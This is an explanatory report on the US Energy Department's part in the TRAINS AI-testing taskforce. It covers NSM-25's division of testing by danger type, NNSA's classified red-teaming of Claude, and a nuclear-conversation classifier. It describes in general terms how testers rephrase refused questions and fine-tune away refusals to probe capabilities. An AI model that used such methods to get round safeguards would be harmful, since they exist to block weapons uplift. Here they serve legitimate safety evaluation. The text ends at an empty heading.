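# The US Department of Energy in the TRAINS Taskforce and its ties to the US AI Safety Institute

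## How the taskforce was formed and what the Energy Department brought to it

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce is a group of US government agencies that work together to test advanced AI models for dangers to national security, such as helping people build weapons or break into computer networks. The US AI Safety Institute, a part of the Department of Commerce that has since changed its name, announced the taskforce on November 20, 2024, and chairs it. The Department of Energy (DOE) and ten of its research laboratories were among the first members.

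DOE has a role in this work mostly because of its history. When Congress created the department in 1977, it inherited the country's nuclear weapons program, including the laboratories that design the weapons. It also gained control over restricted data, the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons and nuclear material under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Those secrets matter for testing because only someone who knows how to make part of a nuclear weapon can tell whether a chatbot's confident instructions for making it are dangerous or nonsense. The correct answer is secret, so few people outside DOE, its laboratories and parts of the military can lawfully make that judgment.

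DOE also has the computers needed to test AI models. The largest models need banks of specialized chips to run, and a tester who wants to use secret material needs a machine cleared to hold it. DOE's laboratories operated four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in 2024, according to the *Memorandum of Understanding* on AI testing that DOE and Commerce signed that year. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* describes new machines planned for two of the laboratories, Argonne and Los Alamos.

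### The two departments

Within DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear weapons. Its mission, according to the Department of Energy's web page *AI*, is to maintain "the safety, security, and reliability of the nuclear stockpile" and prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. DOE has 17 national laboratories, which do research in fields from particle physics to energy storage. Contractors run most of them. Triad National Security, for example, manages Los Alamos for NNSA, so a scientist who tests an AI model there is usually a contractor's employee, not a civil servant.

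The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is the government's center for measurement science. It develops test methods and voluntary standards but does not regulate companies. NIST houses the AI Safety Institute, which it first announced in November 2023, according to MeriTalk, a government technology trade publication. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute*, a June presentation, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly (2024), set out a plan to build a new government capability for directly testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The institute would first test for abilities that could threaten national security and pass its findings back to the developers.

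To do that, the institute needed models to test. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release. Commerce therefore had a way to access the models, and DOE had the nuclear expertise and secure computers.

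DOE already had its own ties to AI companies before the taskforce was formed. NNSA had been testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and Los Alamos was working with OpenAI by July. The taskforce brought together work that several agencies had already begun separately.

### From the executive order to the taskforce

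DOE's formal duty to test AI models dates from October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on AI. The order gave DOE 270 days, until late July 2024, to develop a plan for AI testbeds and tools for evaluating AI models (Federal Register, 2023). DOE was to carry out the plan as far as the law and available money allowed. The order defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of a technology.

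At a minimum, DOE's tools had to evaluate whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do. Biden told DOE to develop guardrails that reduce such risks in the model itself, and to do all of this work solely to guard against the threats. In a separate passage, he told NIST to coordinate with DOE and the National Science Foundation on making testbeds available.

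The list of dangers went well beyond nuclear matters, and that passage did not give DOE the lead over other agencies on any of them. Biden did not settle which agencies would lead on which dangers until a year later.

The Department of Energy (DOE) had already been building testbeds for decades when the taskforce was formed. Its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes (a node is roughly one computer in a cluster). Some are open to outside researchers, while others hold controlled or classified data. DOE also reports that it makes the machines available to several other agencies and that its own teams use testbeds for red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to get harmful output or behavior from a model.

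Much of the work at the seven testbeds involves comparing hardware, rather than catching dangerous chatbots, to find which new chips run scientific programs faster or with less electricity. The Department of Energy (DOE) describes Argonne's AI Testbed as a collection of AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) from companies such as Cerebras and Groq, open to scientists for research. DOE's public pages do not show how much of the testbeds' capacity goes to red-teaming.

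The departments then signed an agreement. Geraldine Richmond, DOE's under secretary for science and innovation, signed on July 22, 2024, four days before the executive order's deadline, and Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, added the last signature on August 22. The departments had intended to announce the agreement within 30 days but waited until October 30, exactly a year after the executive order. In its announcement, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), DOE said its laboratories could now lend the institute "both their technical capacity and their subject matter expertise".

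Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI of October 24, 2024 (NSM-25) divided the testing of frontier models among agencies by type of danger and assigned nuclear and radiological risk to DOE. The next day, DOE published *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), which listed its new duties, including providing expertise, infrastructure and facilities for testing AI models. Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, argued that DOE was unique among federal agencies in "the way we merge science and national security missions".

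NSM-25 is also the document the institute cited as the basis for TRAINS. In the memorandum's section on AI safety, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, Biden told the agencies to coordinate their tests with the institute but did not order a taskforce. The institute appears to have decided on a taskforce itself, less than four weeks after the memorandum.

### The announcement of November 20, 2024

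The institute made its announcement on the first day of a meeting in San Francisco of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of similar bodies from ten founding members, as MeriTalk reported. The fullest version is DOE's copy, the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), which names the ten laboratories. The other founding members, besides the institute as chair, were:

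- the Department of Defense, with both the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and the security of sensitive government networks, and the department's own office for digital technology and AI;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, which is part of the Department of Health and Human Services.

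The subjects included radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Each member would contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and resources. Together they would develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), assess national security risks and hold red-teaming exercises. The institute expected more agencies to join, and by May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten, according to a note on NIST's copy of the announcement.

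These were all statements of intent. The institute did not name any model that the taskforce would test, set a date for a first exercise or commit to publishing results.

### The ten laboratories

Three of the ten are NNSA's weapons laboratories, and they come first in the table.

| Laboratory | Known for |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (NNSA weapons laboratory) | Designed the first atomic bombs; still designs nuclear weapons |
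| Lawrence Livermore, California (NNSA weapons laboratory) | The second weapons design laboratory; El Capitan supercomputer |
| Sandia, New Mexico and California (NNSA weapons laboratory) | Engineering of the non-nuclear parts of weapons |
| Argonne, Illinois | Early reactor research; X-ray science; Aurora supercomputer |
| Brookhaven, New York | Nuclear and particle physics |
| Idaho | Development and testing of nuclear reactors |
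| Lawrence Berkeley, California | Particle accelerators, materials science and biology |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Neutron science and isotopes; Frontier supercomputer |
| Pacific Northwest, Washington | Chemistry, nuclear detection and nonproliferation |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Handling and cleanup of nuclear materials |

DOE gave no reason for picking these ten labs out of its 17. The seven it left out mostly have narrower specialties, such as fusion, particle physics or renewable energy, so DOE seems to have chosen for breadth and nuclear experience. The ten also brought considerable expertise in biology and chemistry, which suggests that DOE did not join only to test for nuclear danger.

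Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has given the clearest account of its own part in the taskforce. Its *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024), published five weeks after the launch, names two representatives: Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who leads a group on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Neither job title relates to nuclear weapons. Baweja described the taskforce as a chance for AI safety experts to evaluate models before deployment and work out what risks they might present to the public. Hodas spoke of exploring the strengths and weaknesses of new AI to learn which safeguards it may need. Neither mentioned a test already under way.

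No similar statement from Oak Ridge, Livermore or Los Alamos is known. It is less certain whether the remaining six laboratories have described their role. Several of the ten publish related work that readers can easily mistake for TRAINS work.

Los Alamos is the best example of what the Energy Department brought to the taskforce. In July 2024, four months before the taskforce was formed, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study with OpenAI of whether GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, could help people with practical biology. Earlier experiments had found that GPT-4 gave a "mild uplift" in providing information that could lead to a biological threat, but they involved only written tasks. In the new study, participants would carry out and troubleshoot a harmless procedure in a laboratory, as a stand-in for a dangerous one, and researchers would measure how much GPT-4o improved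 their success and accuracy. Los Alamos tied the study to Executive Order 14110. Its AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group also works on strategies for reducing AI risks.

A year later, the same laboratory was running OpenAI models on Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). The laboratory was using the models to speed up national security research. This is good evidence that a private company's model can run inside a classified DOE system, but it does not indicate whether anyone has tested one there for danger.

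Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research studies how to find and fix weaknesses in AI systems that an adversary could exploit, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Livermore and DOE's cybersecurity office opened a testbed called Mjölnir in 2026. ExecutiveGov's *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* reports that utilities and others can upload the AI models that help run the electricity grid and see how they hold up under attack. Both efforts mainly address attacks on AI, while TRAINS is at least as concerned with what someone might do with AI's help. The skills overlap, but a laboratory can be very good at protecting AI systems without having done any work on their misuse.

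### What the taskforce lacks

The announcement contains no budget and no charter, which would normally set out who decides what and what members owe one another. A charter may exist inside the government, but the institute did not publish one with the launch. Without its own money, the taskforce depends on what members are willing to spare from their existing funds. The 2024 agreement between DOE and Commerce also commits no funds, and it creates no legally binding obligations.

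The announcement also gave the taskforce no power over AI companies. Executive Order 14110 had gone somewhat further by directing Commerce to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their own red-team tests. That would have let the government see a company's results, but not run its own tests on the model. Under NSM-25, testing by the institute was voluntary, so the taskforce could not compel a developer to provide a model before release.

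As chair, the institute was also in a fairly weak position. It was about a year old, and the announcement gave it no power to give orders to NNSA or the National Security Agency, which were both far larger and held secrets that most of the institute's staff could not see. It could convene the members and negotiate with companies on their behalf.

Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported that the institute's own survival was also in doubt, because Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before the launch and aimed to repeal Executive Order 14110, under which the institute was created. Members of Congress were trying to write the institute into law, but at the launch neither the institute nor the taskforce had a statute to protect it.

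## Which department tests for which danger

NSM-25 and the 2024 agreement between DOE and Commerce divided the testing of AI models among US agencies. NSM-25 stayed in force until June 5, 2026, when President Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The two earlier documents mostly match, and the table combines them.

| Danger | Lead agency | Supporting agencies | Classified tests? |
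|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE, mainly through NNSA | The institute; National Security Agency | Both classified and unclassified |
| Chemical and biological, unclassified tests | The institute | DOE | No |
| Chemical and biological, classified tests | No single lead; DOE, Homeland Security and the institute plan them together | Defense Department | Yes; DOE hosts a pilot |
| Cyberattacks, unclassified tests | The institute | None named | No |
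| Cyberattacks, classified tests | National Security Agency | The institute | Yes |
| Autonomy and loss of control | The institute | None named | No |
| Energy supply and critical infrastructure | None named | None named | Not specified |

Radiological danger comes from spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, as a "dirty bomb" does. Autonomy here means a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human help. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

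### The 2024 agreement

The agreement has a separate list of tasks for each department, all of which the department "intends to" do. Some of the tasks have little to do with dangerous models. For example, several concern privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyze data without exposing it.

According to the text the Department of Energy (DOE) published, it would "lead" evaluations of AI models for radiological and nuclear threats and "perform" evaluations for chemical and biological ones. These evaluations could be classified or unclassified, and could take place before or after a company released the model. Under this wording, DOE's laboratories could test a model for biological danger without being in charge of the government's work on the subject.

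DOE also offered to tell Commerce which of its supercomputers and classified cloud systems were suitable for tests, and to make its best effort to meet Commerce's requests for time on them. Commerce employees could use the classified systems or learn the conclusions of a classified test only if they had a security clearance and a need to know.

Commerce would lead a broader set of evaluations, all unclassified, of how models affect national security, public safety, the economy and society. The agreement lists chemical, biological, cyber, autonomy and loss-of-control threats as examples, so Commerce could add others without amending it.

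Commerce would also lead negotiations with AI companies to get models for both departments to test. This suited the institute, which was about to sign access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. So DOE's tests could depend on what the institute obtained. If a company offered only remote access through its servers, for example, DOE would have no copy to run on a classified machine. But the agreement left each department free to work with anyone else, and NNSA was already testing an Anthropic model when the departments signed.

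Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, and Elizabeth Kelly of the institute were to keep the arrangement running. They expected to meet at least once a year and to talk regularly about red-teaming and national security. Commerce would deal with the laboratories through DOE's program offices, and would put DOE in touch with foreign governments and outside evaluators.

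The agreement is non-binding and unfunded. It runs for five years from August 22, 2024, but either department can leave on 30 days' notice. If DOE's laboratories were too busy to test a model, Commerce could not require them to.

The departments made the agreement under permanent laws that let them cooperate with others, not under Biden's Executive Order 14110. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Trump rescinded that order on January 20, 2025. Nothing in the agreement's terms made it lapse when he did.

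### How NSM-25 divided the work

NSM-25 was a set of presidential orders, so it carried more weight than the agreement. It also brought in agencies that had not signed the agreement. Section 3.3 of the memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contains the instructions on testing.

Biden made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers and told Commerce to build a lasting ability to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release. These tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, autonomy and other risks, but "not including nuclear risk, the assessment of which shall be led by DOE". The institute could help DOE, but it was not supposed to lead nuclear tests, even unclassified ones.

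That exception mentions only nuclear risk. In a later clause, Biden told DOE to develop the ability to test for both nuclear and radiological risk, in coordination with the institute and the National Security Agency. On a strict reading, he might have left unclassified tests for radiological risk to the institute, as one of its "other risks". The 2024 agreement clearly gives DOE the lead on both.

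Classified cyber tests went to the National Security Agency. Its AI Security Center had 120 days to develop a way of measuring how far a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The institute kept the unclassified side. Biden also gave it 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, provided that companies cooperated. The tests were to cover:

- help with cyberattacks;
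- help with developing chemical or biological weapons;
- malicious behavior that a model carries out by itself;
- a model's ability to automate the development of other models that can do these things.

Nuclear weapons are missing from that list, as one would expect from the exception.

Each agency was meant to share its results with the institute within 30 days of finishing an evaluation, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer and recommend what to do about it.

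None of this applied when an agency was deciding whether to buy or use a model. Biden left those evaluations to that agency and kept the institute out of evaluating models for national security use. So when Los Alamos put OpenAI's models on its classified supercomputer in 2025, DOE was responsible for checking that they were fit for the laboratory's own work.

### Chemical and biological danger

NSM-25 does not give Homeland Security the lead on chemical and biological risk, though summaries often say it does. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024), for example, describes Homeland Security as "responsible for chemical and biological threats" in coordination with other agencies. The mistake is natural if one expects each danger to have its own agency.

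Biden gave the unclassified tests to the institute and divided the work on classified tests among DOE, Homeland Security and the institute. The three had 210 days, until May 22, 2025, to draw up a joint roadmap for classified evaluations, in consultation with the Defense Department and others. DOE then had until July 21, 2025, to set up a pilot project with the expertise and facilities to run such tests. As a continuing adviser, Homeland Security would supply information about threats, help judge whether a proposed test was feasible, interpret the results and suggest ways to reduce the risk. The law firm Covington's summary describes the joint roadmap and DOE's pilot correctly.

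DOE was the agency most likely to have the rooms, computers and scientists for classified chemical and biological tests. In its summary of NSM-25, it said it would lead on nuclear and radiological risk but only "coordinate across the U.S. government" on chemical, biological and other threats. Five days later, when DOE announced its agreement with Commerce, it named classified chemical and biological evaluations as a main focus and did not mention nuclear tests. DOE clearly wanted a substantial part in chemical and biological testing, even if another agency was in charge.

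The United States has renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, and testing whether an AI model can help make one may involve steps that look like making one. This may be why Biden asked for a roadmap first. He told the agencies to consider safeguards against others mistaking the tests for weapons development. They also had to work out which tests to run first, how to protect secret material and how to keep the tests going over time.

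Both deadlines fell after Biden left office. The roadmap was for the president's national security adviser, and Biden did not order the agencies to publish it, so they could have written it even if it isn't in the public record.

The institute led unclassified testing, but DOE had said it would also perform unclassified chemical and biological evaluations. Two teams could therefore ask the same model much the same questions about pathogens. Some duplication would help check the results. The departments planned to meet regularly and share their red-teaming methods, but they set no rule for which team should run a particular test.

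### Energy and the power grid

When the Department of Energy (DOE) announced the agreement, it said the two departments intended to evaluate risks to critical infrastructure and energy security. But DOE's list in the agreement does not mention the power grid, pipelines or fuel, so the documents do not quite give DOE the job of testing AI models for dangers to the energy supply.

Commerce's list includes public safety, so the institute would be the most natural choice to run an unclassified test of whether a model could help someone cause a blackout. A classified version would probably count as a cyber test and go to the National Security Agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's role under NSM-25 concerned how to apply the institute's guidance, not how to test models.

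In June 2026, Trump ordered a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's list of agencies for this task includes the National Security Agency, the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but again not DOE. DOE could still help, since its laboratory staff know a great deal about how power systems fail.

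DOE does have a general duty to protect the energy sector. Executive Order 14110 required the lead agency for each infrastructure sector (DOE for energy) to evaluate AI risks in that sector and report to Homeland Security every year, beginning in 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 16 of these sector assessments and one for a subsector. The assessments cover the risks of AI across a whole industry rather than test a particular model.

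The day-to-day work belongs to DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER). Its main program on the subject has three parts, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*:

- "Secure From AI" is about defending energy systems against attackers who use AI.
- "Secure With AI" is about using AI to defend those systems.
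- "Secure AI" is about protecting the AI that utilities themselves use.

Only "Secure From AI" comes close to the purpose of TRAINS. It includes developing evaluations and stress tests to anticipate AI-enabled attacks, which could mean testing what a frontier model can do in an attack on a utility. DOE's description names no model that CESER has tested this way.

Much of the work that DOE describes in detail uses AI for defense. At Sandia, a system called C2E2 uses language models to help grid operators find cyberattacks. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026), it locates the source of a threat with 95% accuracy and cuts data preparation from two months to a few hours. The researchers will next try to stop the models from making things up, which could hide a real attack or set off a needless alarm. Officials also told Federal News Network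 that AI was helping them find weaknesses in the grid (*Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). These results are useful, but they do not measure how much the same kind of model could help an attacker.

Other projects do test AI, though not for misuse such as advising a saboteur. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes four projects that CESER has funded. Three would use AI to detect, explain or respond to attacks. In the fourth, STAISYS, researchers will put AI into simulated energy systems, attack them and measure what goes wrong. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), Livermore's Mjölnir testbed produces similar measurements, such as how likely a utility's model is to behave unsafely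 or leak private data under attack.

CESER may expand its work on hostile uses of AI. CyberScoop reported on a budget request that would shift one CESER division from traditional cybersecurity research toward "AI dominance" and keeping energy systems running during an attack. The office's aims included countering the offensive cyber abilities that AI gives attackers. At a congressional hearing, Democrats questioned how DOE would carry out new work after thousands of firings and departures from the federal government.

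### An example: one model with three dangers

Suppose a company finished a new frontier model in early 2025, when both documents were in force. In the company's own tests, the model answered difficult questions about nuclear materials, helped a beginner with laboratory biology, and found flaws in software that controls power stations.

The institute would ask the company for access on behalf of itself and DOE. It would want access before release and, for the secret tests, a copy of the model that could run on a government machine. The company could refuse, since all of this testing was voluntary. DOE could also approach the company directly, as it had with Anthropic, but the institute was supposed to be the main point of contact.

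The allocation is clearest for nuclear questions, which would go to DOE. NNSA would run both the classified and unclassified tests.

For biology, the institute would lead the unclassified tests, and DOE's laboratories could run their own. A classified test would be harder to arrange. In early 2025 the roadmap was not yet due, and DOE's pilot was not due until July. Biden had not said which agency would decide whether to run one, so the three agencies would have had to settle that among themselves, with Homeland Security advising on whether the test was feasible and what its results meant.

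The software flaws would be a cyber matter, so the institute would lead unclassified tests of whether the model could find and exploit them, and the National Security Agency would handle the classified tests. Neither agency would necessarily know what happens to a regional grid when a particular power station shuts down. DOE's laboratories could tell them, but someone would have to ask, because neither document gave DOE a place in these tests.

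The categories would also overlap if one of the power stations were nuclear. An attack on the station's controls would be a cyber danger for the National Security Agency to test, but it might also release radioactive material, which would make it a radiological danger for DOE. NSM-25 directed the two agencies to coordinate closely on nuclear and radiological testing but did not specify which would lead in such a case.

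Each agency would then have 30 days to share its results with the institute, which would pass on any serious concerns to the company. If DOE found that the model had revealed part of a real nuclear weapon design, the details would be restricted data, and the institute might have to tell the company to fix a problem it could not fully describe. The company could still release the model, because neither document gave any agency the power to block the release.

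## How a nuclear or radiological test was meant to run, and what is known of the results

In NSM-25, Biden told DOE to build a lasting ability to test AI models for nuclear and radiological risks, use it quickly on new frontier models and report to the president every year. The results are secret, so it is hard to tell how much of this DOE did. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models NNSA began testing before Biden signed the memorandum.

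### One model's path through the test

A test would begin with the developer's consent, since DOE's tests, like the institute's, were voluntary. If a company agreed, its model had to be moved to a facility where testers could use secret material. In the White House text, Biden asked for "technical and legal tooling" to make these transfers fast and secure. The technical tools would include a way to copy very large files onto a classified machine without exposing the company's model or the government's secrets. The legal tools would presumably include rules on who may use the copy and what happens to it afterward.

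DOE's facilities also had to accept the government's own models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. NNSA could test an open-weight model without its developer's help, so the developer's consent matters mainly for proprietary models such as Anthropic's Claude.

NNSA would then test the model through automated evaluations and human-led red-teaming. In automated evaluations, software gives the model a set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. Testers can rerun the set on each new version and compare the scores. Question sets go out of date, so Biden told DOE to update them regularly. In red-teaming, an expert talks to the model, follows up on vague answers and rephrases questions the model refuses to answer. Some tests would use restricted data and classified information about threats, while others would be unclassified.

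The tests were meant to cover a model's nuclear and radiological "knowledge, capabilities, and implications", terms Biden did not define. Knowledge presumably means the facts a model can state, and capabilities what it can do with them, such as solving a technical problem. The implications are harder to judge because they depend on what an attacker could already do without AI. For example, a model that correctly repeats a public textbook gives little help to an attacker who already has the book.

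NNSA would test the model largely as the company delivered it and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. A model may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals or make the model more capable in a subject, so it better shows testers what a thief or a skilled user could get out of the model. For its own biology tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of a model, without safeguards, when one is available. A company could give NNSA a similar version, although NSM-25 did not require it.

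NNSA had 30 days to complete its initial evaluations, counted from when it received the model "at an appropriate classification level", so a slow transfer would not count against the deadline. It then had another 30 days to share the results with the institute. If a model reached NNSA on March 1, the initial results would be due on March 31, and the institute might not see them until April 30, by which time the company could have released the model.

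Once a year, DOE would also send the president an assessment, through the national security adviser. It had to:

- summarize the findings on each model tested in the previous 12 months;
- recommend whether anyone needed to fix the problems, including any risk that restricted data might leak;
- state whether the test methods were good enough.

The institute had to write its own yearly report covering the assessments that other agencies shared with it. DOE's findings could therefore reach the president twice, the second time in whatever form DOE had been able to give the institute.

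### Why an outside tester cannot do the work

A company can write its own nuclear questions from public sources, but it cannot lawfully hold the secret answers it would need to grade the most important questions. Hiring a retired weapons scientist would not solve the problem, because retired scientists must still protect those secrets.

The questions can be sensitive too. Weapons designers know which problems are hard and which are trivial, and a reader could learn which are hard from a well-chosen set of questions. Scores can also reveal secrets. If NNSA told a company that its model had answered question 14 correctly, the company could look up the model's answer and would then hold a confirmed secret.

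DOE has long treated restricted data as secret from the moment it is created, whoever produces it. On that view, a model trained only on public documents could generate restricted data by combining them correctly, and the company would then have secret material in its ordinary computer logs without knowing it. This may be why Biden wanted the yearly assessment to cover the steps needed to prevent unauthorized disclosure under the Atomic Energy Act.

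### NNSA's tests of Claude

NNSA's work with Anthropic followed part of this procedure before Biden ordered it. Anthropic dates the formal partnership to February 2024, and NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet that April. Axios reported that the testing took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot program due to run through February 2025.

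In November 2024, Axios was unsure whether such partnerships would survive the change of administration. Anthropic's partnership with NNSA did, and Anthropic described it as continuing in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic also disclosed that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own, did not publish the results of NNSA's, and received only "high-level metrics and guidance" from NNSA.

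So Anthropic was relying on NNSA to assess this danger, and it probably could not see the questions its models had failed. The same system card covers nuclear risk in a single paragraph, with no score, comparison group or limit, but shows that a company can publish much more about biology. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. That is about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was 2.8 times, and the result was close enough that the company could not rule out the need for stronger protections.

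The institute's part in this is unclear. Anthropic credits the institute and its British counterpart with analysis of chemical risk, but names only NNSA for nuclear risk. That matches the division of work in NSM-25. The partnership began several months before TRAINS, so the taskforce cannot have started it. NNSA may later have shared its findings with the taskforce, or with the institute as NSM-25 required, but Anthropic's account describes direct dealings between the company and DOE.

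### The nuclear classifier

The most detailed public results from the partnership concern a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. NNSA and DOE's laboratories helped develop it. Anthropic announced it on August 21, 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

According to Anthropic, NNSA staff first spent a year red-teaming Claude. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier.

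Anthropic needed realistic conversations to check the classifier, but NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic instead generated artificial prompts from examples NNSA provided, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the process.

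The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that almost three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, the classifier missed about 11 of roughly 220 harmful ones.

Eighty harmless conversations is a small sample for judging false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of making no errors on it. In real use, nearly all conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so even a low error rate matters. If 10 in every 100,000 were harmful, a classifier with that 1% error rate would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

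Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic and got some false alarms. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current events. Anthropic caught these errors with a second tool that summarizes several flagged conversations together for more context. In an unplanned test, some of Anthropic's own red-teamers sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing the classifier was running, and it correctly flagged the prompts.

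Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic. The artificial prompts may also have been easier to classify than real ones, because they were based on NNSA's examples and a careful attacker would try to hide the purpose of a question. The results are still good evidence that NNSA can turn secret expertise into something a company can use. They do not show how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons, because the classifier measures what people ask and discuss. Measuring what a model could contribute is the purpose of the tests in NSM-25.

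Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could build similar tools with NNSA. Its account does not mention TRAINS or the institute. In a later post about DOE's Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science, Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects with the department, which again suggests that the two worked together directly.

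### Disclosures in 2026

Anthropic's system cards gave nuclear danger less prominence during 2026. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in its table of contents. By May, the summary in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 listed only chemical and biological weapons. The table of contents in the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists long sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear or radiological ones.

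This does not show that NNSA stopped testing Claude. Anthropic had never published the results, and it may have reorganized its cards around the dangers it tests itself. But politics could also explain a change. Early in 2026, Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

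An NNSA spokesperson said in response that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*), but did not say whether the red-teaming would continue. Testing a model for danger is different from relying on it for work, but both may need a contract and a copy of the model.

OpenAI's direct work with Los Alamos, on biology and on using its models for research, says little about nuclear testing.

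### The deadlines

In NSM-25, Biden set DOE three deadlines for nuclear and radiological testing, counted from October 24, 2024. All three fell after Trump took office on January 20, 2025, but they still applied because Trump left NSM-25 in force until June 2026.

| Deadline | DOE's task | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | Seek to develop the ability to test models rapidly and systematically | NNSA had already red-teamed Claude in a top secret environment |
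| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it | Anthropic confirmed in May that the partnership continued, but gave no dates for individual tests |
| July 21, 2025 (270 days) | Send the president the first yearly assessment | Biden did not order DOE to publish it |

The evidence is strongest for the first deadline, partly because the order only required DOE to "seek to develop" the capability. The Claude pilot shows that NNSA could get a proprietary model into a secure environment and have experts question it there. It does not show whether NNSA had automated evaluations or whether the testers used restricted data. An environment approved for top secret information is not necessarily approved for restricted data, which has its own legal rules.

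Anthropic's description of a year of red-teaming does not show whether NNSA could finish an initial evaluation in 30 days. NNSA may have produced first results quickly and then continued testing, or it may have needed much longer to produce them.

Only one yearly assessment may have come due before Trump rescinded the memorandum. If DOE sent the first on July 21, 2025, the next would have been due a year later, about six weeks after the rescission.

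### Consent, secrecy and money

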